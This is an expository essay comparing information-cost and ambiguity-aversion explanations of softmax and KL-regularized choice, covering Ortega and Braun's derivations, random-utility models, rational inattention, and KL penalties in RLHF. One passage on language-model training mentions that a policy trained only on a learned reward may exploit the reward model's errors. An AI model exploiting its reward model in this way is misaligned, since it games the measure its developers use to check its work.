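# Information-cost and ambiguity-aversion explanations of softmax and KL-regularized choice

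## Softmax, KL penalties and the two explanations of caution

KL-regularized choice models an agent that weighs expected reward against the distance between its behaviour and a default policy, which is how it would act if it did not optimize. The agent is cautious in the everyday sense that it favours high-scoring actions without abandoning its usual ones, and it randomizes where a plain maximizer would always take the top-scoring action. Economists and control engineers use the model, and AI developers use it to fine-tune language models.

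Some researchers interpret the penalty for leaving the default as the effort of thinking or paying attention, while others interpret it as protection against an adversary who tampers with the rewards. Both interpretations lead to the same formula, which raises the question of whether the choice between them has any consequences.

### The objective and its solution

Suppose an agent must take one action from a finite list. A utility function U(a) gives each action a score, and the default policy p0(a) gives the probability with which the agent would take it without optimizing. The agent chooses a new policy p, a new set of probabilities over the same actions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far p has moved from p0:

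KL(p, p0) = Σ p(a)·log[p(a)/p0(a)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it is large when p puts weight on actions that are rare under p0. Moving to certainty on an action with default probability 0.01, for instance, takes log 100, or about 4.6 nats. The agent maximizes

J(p) = Σ p(a)·U(a) − λ·KL(p, p0)

where λ is the price of information, in units of utility per nat. (The name comes from the first of the two readings and proves nothing in its favour. Papers also write the same quantity as 1/β, as β or as a temperature.)

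The solution takes a few lines. Let Z = Σ p0(a)·exp(U(a)/λ), and let q(a) = p0(a)·exp(U(a)/λ)/Z. The numbers q(a) add up to one, so q is itself a policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives U(a) = λ·log[q(a)/p0(a)] + λ·log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

J(p) = λ·log Z − λ·KL(p, q)

The first term does not depend on p. The second is never positive, and it vanishes only when p equals q. So the best policy is q, with p proportional to p0·exp(U/λ), and the value it achieves is

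F = λ·log Z = λ·log E_p0[exp(U/λ)]

where E_p0 is the average under the default. When the default is uniform, this is the softmax or logit rule. As λ approaches zero the agent takes the highest-scoring action available to it, and as λ grows without limit it falls back on p0. An action with zero default probability keeps zero probability at any λ, however high its score.

In the example used throughout, an assistant can "ask" for clarification, "act" on its instructions as they stand, or take a "shortcut" that scores very well but that it almost never takes by default. The example uses λ = 1.

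| Action | Default p0 | Score U | p0·exp(U) | Policy p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask | 0.90 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.669 |
| act | 0.09 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.182 |
| shortcut | 0.01 | 3 | 0.201 | 0.149 |

The fourth column adds up to about 1.346, and F is the logarithm of that, about 0.297. The expected score rises from 0.12 under the default to 0.630, and subtracting the divergence of 0.333 nats from 0.630 gives the same 0.297. The shortcut is fifteen times as likely as it was under the default, but the agent still asks two times out of three.

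### The same formula in language-model training

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible completions of a prompt, so each completion is an action and the model is a policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements about which of two completions is better and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the language model so that its completions score well. The default policy is the reference model, a fixed copy of the language model usually taken from the previous training stage. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a KL penalty against this reference was still the most popular regularizer in RLHF in 2026. There are too many possible completions to sum over, so developers estimate the KL penalty by sampling completions from the model being trained and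 averaging the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. The formula for p describes the optimum of the penalized objective, which actual training only approaches.

Developers add the penalty mainly as a safeguard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy maximizing only the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. Lambert lists symptoms including repeated text, switches between languages and nonsense.

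The way developers have set λ does not clearly follow from that purpose, even though the purpose sounds like the adversary reading. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the objective from work on optimal control by Kappen and Todorov in the mid-2000s to Ziegler and colleagues, who applied it to language models in 2019. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 10* that Ziegler's team chose a target for the KL divergence and used a controller that raised λ when the divergence exceeded the target and lowered it when the divergence fell short. In that set-up, λ is whatever value keeps the divergence near the target, and it measures neither information cost nor anyone's distrust of the reward model.

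Many newer recipes omit the KL penalty. Lambert cites the language model GLM-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3 as examples, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several works that report better performance without a KL term. Reasoning models learn largely from rewards that a program can check, which Lambert considers much less prone to over-optimization. This fits the idea that λ reflects distrust of the rewards, but only loosely. GLM-5's developers dropped the term to speed up improvement, and in TMax, a training recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered reward.

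### Two readings of the penalty

The information-cost reading starts from the difficulty of choosing well. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a search for the longest straw in a huge, disordered pile. Measuring every straw is impractical, so a sensible person tests a few at random and stops at one that is long enough. In the paper's account, deliberation turns a prior policy into a posterior one, and the KL term is the information cost of that change, which the paper derives from axioms about search. λ is the exchange rate between information and utility. On this reading, the assistant in the example keeps asking most of the time because the information cost of reaching a better policy would outweigh the gain in utility.

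The other explanation relies on ambiguity, which is uncertainty that an agent does not describe with a single probability distribution. The standard example comes from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). In the version Siniscalchi presents in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions, and a winning bet pays $10. Most people would rather bet on red than on green. Most would also rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than green and the second requires the opposite, since blue wins in both bets. A person who ranks bets by their worst possible chance of winning would make both choices. Red has a known one-third chance of winning, while green's chance could be zero. "Green or blue" has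 a known two-thirds chance, while the chance for "red or blue" could be as low as one third. Ellsberg described a milder tendency, writing that people do not actually expect the worst but act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply.

The ambiguity-aversion reading applies this attitude to the scores of actions instead of the colours of balls. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, prove that maximizing J yields the same policy as a game against an imaginary adversary who lowers the agent's payoffs and incurs a penalty for doing so. A larger λ means a stronger adversary. On this reading, the assistant holds back from the shortcut because it shouldn't rely entirely on a score of 3 for an action it hardly ever takes.

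Pedro Ortega is the first author of both papers, and he and his co-authors treat the two explanations as compatible. Ortega and Lee combine them when they conclude that agents who randomize "are essentially expressing their information limitations by protecting themselves from undesired outcomes". Roboticists have also used the penalty to limit the information lost when a policy changes, and others have justified it as an aid to optimization or as a form of probabilistic inference.

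### Three measures of caution

"Caution" can mean several things here, and they do not always move together. It will stand for one of three quantities, named each time:

- the probability left on default behaviour, which in the example is the probability of "ask";
- the probability given to a high-scoring rare action, the "shortcut", where a lower figure means more caution;
- the guaranteed reward if the reward function is wrong.

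The last of these requires specifying how the reward function might be wrong. Let C(a) be the score of action a minus its true reward. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that a policy's true expected reward is at least J(p) for every error in a certain set. For a KL penalty, the set contains each C for which the average of exp(C/λ) under the default policy is at most 1. The worst errors in the set lower the reward to exactly J(p), so J(p) is the guaranteed reward, and the KL-regularized policy has the highest guarantee. At λ = 1, four policies compare as follows.

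| Policy | Probability of "ask" | Probability of "shortcut" | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.120 |
| KL-regularized | 0.669 | 0.149 | 0.297 |
| Always "act" | 0 | 0 | −1.408 |
| Always "shortcut" | 0 | 1 | −1.605 |

The default is more cautious than the KL-regularized policy when measured by either probability, but less cautious when measured by guaranteed reward. An agent that always acts never uses the shortcut, so it is the most cautious of the four on one measure and nearly the least cautious on another.

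The guarantee also covers only a limited set of errors. Within the set, the score of an action can overstate its reward by at most λ·log(1/p0(a)). That allows an error of 4.6 for the shortcut but only 0.105 for asking, so the default policy determines how much overstatement the guarantee covers for each action. The set also excludes any error that overstates some rewards without understating others. Suppose the shortcut is worth 0 and the other two scores are correct. The default average of exp(C) is then about 1.19, above the limit of 1, so the error lies outside the set, and the policy earns 0.182 instead of the guaranteed 0.297. The set grows with λ. At λ = 2 the guarantee drops to 0.178 but covers more errors, so two guarantees are comparable only when they refer to the same set.

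### When the reading can make a difference

When the scores, the default and λ are fixed, the information-cost and ambiguity-aversion readings both give choice probabilities of 0.669, 0.182 and 0.149. We therefore could not tell which reading is correct from the agent's choices under those conditions, however many we observed.

The two explanations differ on how λ and the default p0 change with circumstances. On the information-cost reading, λ depends on the agent's resources, so faster hardware or more time should lower it, while news that the reward model is unreliable should not change it. On the ambiguity-aversion reading, λ depends on how much the agent trusts its scores, and faster hardware changes it only if the agent uses the hardware to check them. The default is the habit or prior knowledge from which deliberation starts on the first reading, and a record of which scores deserve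 trust on the second. Both parameters have large effects in the example. Halving λ raises the probability of the shortcut from 0.149 to 0.720. Keeping λ fixed and raising the shortcut's default probability from 0.01 to 0.05, with the difference taken from "ask", raises it to 0.476.

Neither reading by itself supplies rules linking λ to the circumstances. Ortega and colleagues assume that time, memory and every other constraint can be condensed into one parameter, but this does not determine how far λ falls when computing power doubles. Someone who chooses λ after seeing the behaviour can fit almost anything, so a prediction supports a reading only if the link between λ and the circumstances was stated beforehand.

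One parameter may also combine two effects. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that the coefficient that holds a policy near its reference and the coefficient that limits an adversary over uncertain rewards have distinct roles and need not be equal, though they equate them for simplicity. When the uncertainty about a score is Gaussian, their adversary reduces that score by its variance divided by twice the second coefficient. If the shortcut's score has a standard deviation of 2, the other scores are certain and both coefficients are 1, the shortcut's effective score falls from 3 to 1, and its probability from 0.149 to 0.023. The ordinary KL penalty cannot produce that difference, because it does not depend on how uncertain an action's score is. An agent might well have information costs and distrust its rewards at the same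 time, with a different coefficient for each, and a single set of choice probabilities would not separate the two effects.

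## Deriving softmax from a cost of deliberation

The effort of deliberation could be measured in minutes, joules or the number of options examined, and none of these is obviously a KL divergence, so the information-cost reading needs an argument that links effort to this formula. Ortega and Braun (2012) offer one in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*. They state conditions that any measure of processing cost should meet and prove that only a logarithm meets them.

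### Three conditions and a logarithm

Ortega and Braun treat thinking as the narrowing of possibilities. An agent starts with the information that B holds and moves to the more specific information that A holds as well. The move has a cost ρ(A|B), which could be in dollars, time or any other scale of effort. They require three things of it:

- The cost depends only on the conditional probability of A given B, so ρ(A|B) = f(p(A|B)) for some function f.
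- Costs add up, so that narrowing in two steps costs as much in total as narrowing all at once.
- Reaching a less probable state costs more.

Suppose the two steps have probabilities r and s. Together they have probability rs, so additivity requires f(rs) = f(r) + f(s). Now write each probability as exp(−x) and let g(x) = f(exp(−x)). The requirement becomes g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y), which makes g proportional to x at every rational number. Because g also has to increase with x, it cannot leave that straight line in between. So g(x) = λx, and

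f(r) = −λ·log r

for some positive λ. The conditions settle the shape of the cost but leave λ open.

The proof is short and sound, so any doubts must concern its conditions. The first is stronger than it looks, since it makes two tasks equally costly whenever their targets are equally improbable, whatever method the agent uses. The second condition, additivity, is also restrictive. Ortega and colleagues illustrate the cost with an agent that draws points at random until one lands in a target. A target with probability 1/100 takes 100 draws on average. If the agent can first narrow the field to a tenth, and then to a tenth of that, it needs only 10 + 10 = 20. The expected number of draws therefore violates additivity, but its logarithm satisfies it. Ortega and colleagues adopt the logarithm as the cost, which does not fit an agent whose cost is proportional to the number of draws.

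### From the logarithm to the objective

So far the cost applies to events, and the penalty in J applies to policies. The shortest bridge between them is in a technical note, Ortega (2024), *Why does every choice come with an entropy tax?* Let c be the agent's information before deliberation and d its narrower information afterwards. The default policy is then p0(a) = P(a|c), and the new policy is p(a) = P(a|d). Deliberation also narrows the possibilities within each action, at a cost of

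k(a) = −λ·log[P(a and d)/P(a and c)]

The ratio in brackets equals P(d|c)·p(a)/p0(a). Taking logarithms, multiplying by −λ and averaging over the new policy gives

−λ·log P(d|c) = Σ p(a)·k(a) + λ·KL(p, p0)

The left side is the total cost of deliberation. The right side contains the average cost of the individual actions and a KL term, which Ortega calls a "choice tax".

This equation is an identity, not the result of an optimization. To obtain an objective, Ortega replaces the costs k(a) with arbitrary numbers, reverses the signs and treats "negative costs plus a constant" as utilities. Minimizing the total cost then becomes maximizing J. The 2012 paper takes the same steps in a different order. It defines an action's utility as the amount by which a gain lowers that action's accumulated cost. The softmax formula follows from this definition, and the paper then proves that the softmax policy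 maximizes J.

The logarithm, the identity and the maximizing policy are all proved, but it is an assumption that utilities are costs with the sign reversed, on the same scale as information. In the example of the assistant that can ask, act or take a shortcut, this assumption determines how most of the cost of deliberation is treated. The scores are 0, 1 and 3, so the smallest constant that keeps every cost non-negative is 3, which gives costs k of 3, 2 and 0. At λ = 1, the total cost of deliberation is 2.703, the sum of an average k of 2.370 and a KL term of 0.333. The measure that Ortega and Braun derived from their conditions is this total, but only the KL term, about an eighth of it, appears in J as a penalty. The rest enters J as utility.

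This may be acceptable for an agent whose preferences are nothing but its tendencies to choose. It is harder to accept when the scores come from elsewhere, such as a reward model, because the identity then gives no reason why an agent pursuing those scores should be subject to a KL penalty.

### Deliberation as elementary steps

Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, avoid that assumption by treating utility and probability as independent from the start. They also require less of a cost function. Their building block, the elementary computation, moves a little probability from one option to another that is already at least as likely. It reverses the Pigou–Dalton transfer from welfare economics, which moves income from a richer person to a poorer one. Each elementary computation makes the distribution less even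 and so reduces uncertainty.

When the default is uneven, the comparison uses the ratio p(a)/p0(a) instead of the probability p(a). These ratios all equal 1 under the default. Under the KL-regularized policy in the example, they are 0.74 for "ask", 2.0 for "act" and 14.9 for the shortcut, so deliberation has moved probability from "ask" to the other two actions.

In this account, a cost function is any measure that is zero at the default, does not depend on how the options are labeled, and rises with every step that reduces uncertainty. Many measures qualify, including the f-divergences, which have the form Σ p0(a)·f(p(a)/p0(a)) with f strictly convex and f(1) = 0. KL is the f-divergence with f(t) = t·log t. Gottwald and Braun prove that a cost function must be proportional to KL if it is additive, meaning that a decision has the same total cost whether it is made in one step or several.

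They also suggest that KL might be the part of the cost that no better procedure can remove. They argue that under every f-divergence, making a decision in one step costs at least as much as making it in stages, with KL as the limiting case. The table tests this for choosing one of eight equally likely options, with each measure scaled so that choosing between two equally likely options costs 1.

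| Cost function | All at once | Three successive halvings |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 3 | 3 |
| Chi-squared, Σ (p − p0)²/p0 | 7 | 3 |
| Squared Hellinger distance, Σ (√p − √p0)² | 2.21 | 3 |

Chi-squared behaves as Gottwald and Braun describe, but their suggestion does not hold in general, because the squared Hellinger distance is also an f-divergence and assigns a lower cost to the single step than to several. They made the suggestion tentatively, and they list as an open question which cost functions can be written as a multiple of KL plus a non-negative term. KL's special status depends on additivity, which Ortega and Braun had already assumed.

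Another of their results is more useful to the information-cost reading. As λ falls, the KL-regularized policy becomes less uncertain relative to the default under every cost function that meets their definition, not just KL. The agent's deliberation cost therefore rises along this path of policies, whichever of these functions measures it. But an agent whose real cost is chi-squared would generally do better with a policy that is not on the path.

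### Older routes to the same formula

Psychologists and economists had derived softmax choice long before anyone proposed an information cost. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce took as an axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. If the assistant loses the option to "act", the odds of "ask" against the shortcut stay at about 4.5 to 1, and the two probabilities rise to 0.818 and 0.182. The axiom implies that each option has a fixed positive weight w(a) and that its probability is its share of the total weight of the available options. Writing w(a) as p0(a)·exp(U(a)/λ) gives KL-regularized choice, but any positive weights can be written this way. Luce's model was one of the standard models of this kind by the time McFadden surveyed them in *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976).

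Daniel McFadden's own derivation, associated with *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972), uses a random-utility model, in which the agent always takes the option it values most but part of that value is invisible to the observer. To get KL-regularized choice, let the value of an action be

U(a) + λ·log p0(a) + λ·ε(a)

where the ε(a) are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a long right tail. A Gumbel draw is minus the logarithm of a waiting time for an event that occurs at a constant rate. Picking the highest value is therefore the same as picking whichever of several alarms rings first, when alarm a rings at the rate p0(a)·exp(U(a)/λ). An alarm's chance of ringing first is its share of the total rate, which is again the softmax formula.

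In this model λ is the size of the noise, and deliberation has no cost. The KL term still appears, because if the noise has mean zero, the average of log p0(a) + ε(a) for the chosen action is exactly −KL(p, p0). The 0.333 is a cost in the information-cost reading, but for McFadden's agent it is the net effect of the default and the unobserved tastes on the value of the chosen action.

Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, show that each noise distribution in a broad class has a matching cost function, a "generalized entropy", that produces the same choice probabilities, and that each such cost function has a matching noise distribution. Gumbel noise, for example, corresponds to Shannon entropy. However, *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) points out that costs of this kind need not rise when the agent obtains better information, so one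 cannot generally interpret them as the cost of information.

In Mattsson and Weibull's *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes* (2000), the disutility comes from carrying out a choice. The agent knows which outcome it wants but has to make an effort to avoid mistakes in bringing it about, and it subtracts the disutility of that effort from its utility. Weibull and van Damme (1998) had earlier used a similar idea in game theory, where players accept some disutility to reduce the probability of playing an unintended strategy. Mattsson and Weibull derive the form of the disutility from axioms. According to Gottwald and Braun, these axioms require it to be monotonic for uniform distributions and unchanged when a decision is split into parts, and they lead to KL divergence.

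This model differs from ordinary random utility in the value it gives to a menu. Ten options that each score 1 are worth 1 + log 10, or about 3.3, to a random-utility agent with λ = 1 and no default term, because one of the ten is likely to get a high random draw. Mattsson and Weibull normalize for the number of options, which keeps the value at 1. Each option has a choice probability of one tenth in both models.

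KL-regularized choice can also be derived without assuming costs, noise or mistakes. Suppose an observer knows an agent's default and its average score, and wants to guess its policy while assuming as little else as possible. Following the principle of minimum relative entropy, the observer chooses the policy closest to the default in KL among those with that average score. For an average of 0.630 in the example, this is the KL-regularized policy at λ = 1. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, call this "free energy from constraints", where "free energy" is the physicists' name for an objective like J. In this derivation, λ is only the number that makes the policy's average score match the known average.

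Other papers label the penalty differently. *Online discrete optimization in social networks in the presence of Knightian uncertainty* (2013) presents the KL penalty as the inertia of an agent that knows the cost of every action exactly. *Nonexchangeable logit dynamics with cost constraints* (2026) calls the same kind of term an "exploration cost".

We cannot distinguish these accounts from choice probabilities alone. If a policy p and a default p0 both give positive probability to every action, then for any λ, setting U(a) = λ·log[p(a)/p0(a)] makes the formula reproduce p exactly. The probabilities are the same whether the agent is deliberating at a cost, following noisy tastes or making slips. Fixing the scores U(a) in advance removes some of this freedom, but all the accounts still give the same formula. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2016), in *Rational Imprecision*, prove a similar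 equivalence between an entropy-cost model, a model of how the brain represents value and a rule about choices.

Yet the accounts differ on why the assistant asks for clarification. It may have preferred asking at that moment, intended to do something else and slipped, or stopped thinking before it reached a better option. None of these explanations involves caution, in the sense of holding back because a score might be wrong.

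### An agent that runs out of resources

In Ortega and Lee's account, the agent does not weigh the cost of deliberation against its benefit, and is not allowed to reason about its costs at all. It tries to maximize ordinary expected utility and then runs out of resources. It looks as if it had been maximizing J only to an outside observer.

The reason is a regress that Ortega and colleagues describe. An agent that maximizes utility minus the cost of thinking has a new maximization problem, usually harder than the original, and solving that problem has a cost too. Including the new cost creates a third problem, and so on. They stop the regress by assuming that something interrupts the agent at a moment it cannot foresee, and it must then commit to whatever policy it has reached.

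This answers the regress but weakens the explanation. If the agent never trades utility against information, λ is not a weight that it puts on information, or even a number that it knows. An interruption also doesn't produce softmax by itself. Suppose the assistant has time for sixteen draws from its default policy and takes the best action among them. It then uses the shortcut with probability 0.149, as the KL-regularized agent does, but it asks with probability 0.185, compared with 0.669 for the KL-regularized agent. With scores of 0, 1 and 3, no value of λ reproduces this behaviour.

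Ortega and colleagues describe a procedure that gives exactly the right probabilities. The agent draws an action from the default and accepts it with probability exp((U(a) − U*)/λ), where U* is the highest score available, repeating until it accepts one. The agent never calculates J or a KL divergence, so a process can fit the formula without representing it. But the agent stops when it accepts an action, not when its resources run out. It also needs λ to apply the acceptance test, because λ sets how demanding the test is.

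An observer could still assign the sixteen-draw agent different scores and describe it as maximizing J. Ortega and Lee acknowledge that one can construct an objective that makes any given policy optimal. The "as if" claim is therefore informative only when the scores, and preferably λ, are determined independently of the choices they are meant to explain.

KL would be easier to justify as a cost of deliberation if it matched a cost that one could measure in a machine. Ortega and Braun's physical argument begins with a single gas molecule in a box. Compressing its space to a fraction p of the original volume at constant temperature takes work proportional to −log p, about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per nat at room temperature. They extend the formula to setting a coin, a door or a train to a desired position, with a larger conversion factor for each. The extension is doubtful because the logarithmic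 cost grows without limit as p shrinks, while the work needed may not. If a train already faces the right way with probability p, someone who turns it around only when necessary does a fixed amount of work with probability 1 − p, so the average never exceeds that amount.

The amount of computation also depends on the algorithm, as well as on the two distributions. Gottwald and Braun observe that checking a list item by item takes longer than repeatedly halving a sorted one, although both searches can end with the same certainty about the same item. A fine-tuned language model normally performs the same arithmetic per word as its reference model, even if its policy has moved many nats away. Ortega and colleagues concede that nobody knows the exact relationship between their information constraints and the usual measures of time and memory.

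Defenders have two replies. Ortega argues that the cost is unavoidable because any shift from prior to posterior probabilities incurs it. This follows from the three conditions, but the dispute is about whether a particular machine's costs meet those conditions. Gottwald and Braun more modestly offer the KL-regularized agent as a baseline that assumes nothing about a decision-maker's inner workings, to which real systems with additional constraints can be compared. Such a baseline does not have to match a machine's actual energy use, so it cannot show that the KL term is the cost any particular machine incurs.

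## Rational inattention, where the default is itself chosen

The accounts so far take the agent's default policy as given. In economists' models of rational inattention, the agent is uncertain about the world and can learn more at an information cost, and its default policy follows from the optimal way to learn. The cost applies to learning about the world rather than to changing the policy, which gives the information-cost reading a more concrete meaning.

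Christopher Sims proposed rational inattention to explain why people and firms react slowly and erratically to economic news. In *Implications of rational inattention* (2003), actions depend on observations only through a channel of limited capacity, like a data connection that carries a limited number of bits per second. People may not use prices and interest rates even when they are free to look up, because nobody can attend to everything. Sims's *Rational Inattention* (2006) limits the idea to information of this kind. A clinical trial, a consumer focus group and a look outside to see if it is raining can each provide one bit by settling a fifty-fifty question, but Sims sees no use in treating those bits as drawn from a limited capacity.

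Limited attention can produce behaviour that looks like caution. In one of Sims's examples, people decide how much of their wealth to spend now without knowing exactly how much they have, and having nothing left later would be disastrous. With full information, they would spend half. With limited attention, the people who spend a given amount have, on average, more than twice that amount. Sims describes this as precautionary saving due to information costs. The people assign ordinary probabilities to their wealth, so the example involves no ambiguity.

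### From mutual information to a weighted softmax

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, apply Sims's idea to a choice from a list. The utility U(a, s) of action a depends on a state s, which the agent does not know but to which it assigns a prior probability μ(s). Before acting, the agent can gather any evidence about the state, with any pattern of errors. It gains nothing by distinguishing between two pieces of evidence that lead to the same action, so each signal amounts to a recommendation of one action. The agent's plan is therefore a policy p(a|s) for each state, and its average choice frequencies are

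m(a) = Σ μ(s)·p(a|s)

The mutual information between state and action is the average divergence of these policies from their own average:

I = Σ μ(s)·KL(p(·|s), m)

The mutual information I between the state and the agent's action is zero when the agent behaves the same way in every state. The agent maximizes expected utility minus λ·I. Matějka and McKay motivate this cost with yes-or-no questions. If all questions cost the same and the agent may ask any of them, the cost is proportional to the expected number of questions, at about 1.44 questions per nat.

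The solution builds on KL-regularized choice. For any policy d that is the same in every state,

Σ μ(s)·KL(p(·|s), d) = I + KL(m, d)

The last term is zero when d equals m and positive otherwise, so I is the smallest average divergence that any single default allows. An agent that pays for mutual information is thus in the same position as one that pays a KL penalty for leaving a default but may choose the default itself. Once it has chosen d, it faces a separate KL-regularized choice in each state, with value λ·log Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ d(a)·exp(U(a, s)/λ). The best default maximizes the average of these values:

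Σ μ(s)·λ·log Z(s)

At the maximum d equals m, which leads to Matějka and McKay's theorem:

p(a|s) = m(a)·exp(U(a, s)/λ) / Σ_b m(b)·exp(U(b, s)/λ)

This is the KL-regularized choice rule with the agent's average choice frequencies, m, in place of p0. If the actions are interchangeable under the prior, m is uniform and the rule reduces to ordinary softmax.

### Guessing the state

Suppose there are two states, and the agent earns a reward r for guessing the right one and nothing otherwise. When the states are equally likely, it makes each guess half the time on average, and the formula gives an accuracy of

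exp(r/λ) / (1 + exp(r/λ))

The probability of choosing the rewarded action is 0.731 when r/λ = 1 and 0.881 when r/λ = 2. When r/λ = 1, the agent acquires 0.111 nats of information. If λ = 1, the information cost is also 0.111, and the expected reward rises from 0.5 to 0.731.

Now let one state have a prior probability of 0.9. At r/λ = 1 the agent learns nothing and always guesses the likely state, so it is right 90% of the time. An agent that learns at all in this problem ends up with a confidence of exp(r/λ)/(1 + exp(r/λ)) in whichever guess it makes, whatever the prior. At r/λ = 1 that would be 0.731, but the agent is already 90% sure before looking, so learning is not worthwhile. It becomes worthwhile only when r/λ exceeds log 9, or about 2.20.

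At r/λ = 3 the agent does learn, and its accuracy is 0.953. It guesses the unlikely state about 5.8% of the time. When the unlikely state occurs, the agent guesses it correctly 55% of the time, compared with never at r/λ = 1.

### Options that drop out

At r/λ = 1, the agent's consideration set, the options it chooses with positive probability, contains only the guess of the likely state. An option is outside the set when the average over states of exp(U(a, s)/λ)/Z(s) is at most 1, where Z(s) is computed using the agent's own average choice frequencies. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) credits this test to Caplin, Dean and Leahy. If the default gave the option a tiny weight, the agent would choose it with an overall frequency of about that weight times this average. When the average is below 1, the agent would choose the option less often than the default does,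 so the best default gives it no weight. For the guess of the unlikely state, the average is 0.9·exp(−1) + 0.1·exp(1) = 0.603 at r/λ = 1. At r/λ = 3 it is 2.05, and the guess enters the set.

A rationally inattentive agent knows that the excluded option exists but leaves it out because finding the occasions when it would be best takes too much attention. Matějka and McKay point out that in other models of consideration sets, a person may overlook an option altogether. Maćkowiak and colleagues give the example of an employer deciding whether to hire applicants who are each worth half a unit more or less than a fixed threshold. If an applicant's expected value is more than about 0.4 above or below the threshold, the employer decides without looking further. That prior expectation could rest on the applicant's gender or race, so inattention can worsen discrimination.

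Adding an option can also lead an agent to choose one it had neglected. Matějka and McKay prove this with an example, and the following numbers fit it. Let λ = 1, and let states A and B have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3.

| Option | Utility in A | Utility in B | Average frequency without the gamble | Average frequency with the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Bet on B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.303 |
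| Gamble on A | 3 | −3 | – | 0.697 |

Without the gamble, the agent takes the safe option and learns nothing. The gamble makes it worth finding out which state holds, and an agent with good evidence for B does better betting on B than taking the safe option. With a fixed default, adding an option can only lower the probabilities of the others.

### A price or a limit

In Matějka and McKay's model, the agent can acquire as much information as it wants but loses λ units of utility per nat, while Sims gave the agent a fixed capacity. Both versions lead to the same formula in any single problem, but with a fixed capacity λ is a shadow price, the utility that one more nat would add. The versions differ when the problem changes. The table compares an agent that loses 1 unit of utility per nat with one that can use up to 0.111 nats without losing any utility.

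| Prior on the likelier state | Reward | Nats bought at a price of 1 | Accuracy with the price | Accuracy with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.328 | 0.881 | 0.731 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.945 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.134 | 0.953 | 0.945 |

An agent with a capacity limit uses all its capacity for any positive reward, however small, so a larger reward does not make it more accurate. With equal priors, doubling the reward doubles the shadow price λ. Since λ then depends on the task as well as on the agent's resources, the prediction that only resources should change λ requires the version with a fixed price per unit of information.

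*Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017), which models a manager's decisions, allows either a constant price or a hard limit, and describes the price as the value of using the manager's attention. This suggests that a constant price is appropriate for one small decision among many that compete for the same attention, while a hard limit is appropriate for a decision that takes up all the available attention. The KL target that Ziegler's team used in language-model training resembles the hard limit, although it applied to divergence from a fixed reference model.

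### Why a reference model is a different kind of default

The assistant that can ask, act or take a shortcut knows its scores for certain. There is only one state, so its policy is its average policy, and the mutual information is zero whatever it does. A rationally inattentive assistant would therefore take the shortcut every time. To explain its usual mix of actions by inattention, we would have to treat the scores as describing one of many situations that the assistant must tell apart. The default probabilities would then have to be the average frequencies with which it takes each action across those situations.

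In fine-tuning, the reference model stays the same even if it suits the task badly. In the state-guessing example with the 0.9 prior and r = λ = 1, a KL-regularized agent whose default is fixed at half and half is right 73.1% of the time in either state, which is worse than always guessing the likely state. Its average penalty is 0.111 nats, but only 0.041 of that is mutual information. The other 0.070 is KL(m, d), the penalty for favouring one guess overall, which requires no attention to the state.

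Resetting the default after each round to the agent's own average behaviour would raise the average frequency of the likely guess from 0.5 to 0.685, then to 0.814 and 0.892, and eventually towards 1, which is the inattentive solution. A fixed reference model prevents this adjustment.

Fine-tuning also differs because the reference model responds to the prompt. If we treat the prompt as the state, the KL penalty is zero for a model that copies its reference, even though its answers carry a lot of information about the state. The penalty may be large for a model that gives every prompt the same answer, which carries no information about the state.

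A KL penalty against a fixed reference includes more than the cost of attention in Sims's sense, even if the reference model's response to each prompt is treated as prior knowledge and only information beyond it is counted. For the penalty to measure only that cost, the policy, averaged over whatever remains unknown, would have to match the reference. But developers fine-tune a model largely to change its average behaviour, for instance to make it more helpful on every prompt.

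Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, provides a cost for the missing part. In Engh's model, a person finds options in surroundings where some are more common than others. Let d(a) be the share of each option in those surroundings. The person pays to "filter" the surroundings, which moves the average choice from d to m, and to "sort" the options, which matches them to states. The total cost is

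η·λ·KL(m, d) + λ·I

where η, between 0 and 1, is the price of filtering relative to sorting. The resulting choice probabilities are proportional to

d(a)^η · m(a)^(1−η) · exp(U(a, s)/λ)

Setting η = 0 gives rational inattention, and η = 1 gives KL-regularized choice with a fixed default. For any η above zero, the person chooses every available option with positive probability. In the problem with the 0.9 prior, when r/λ = 1 and the default is even, the person guesses the unlikely state with average probability 0 at η = 0, 0.195 at η = 0.5 and 0.315 at η = 1.

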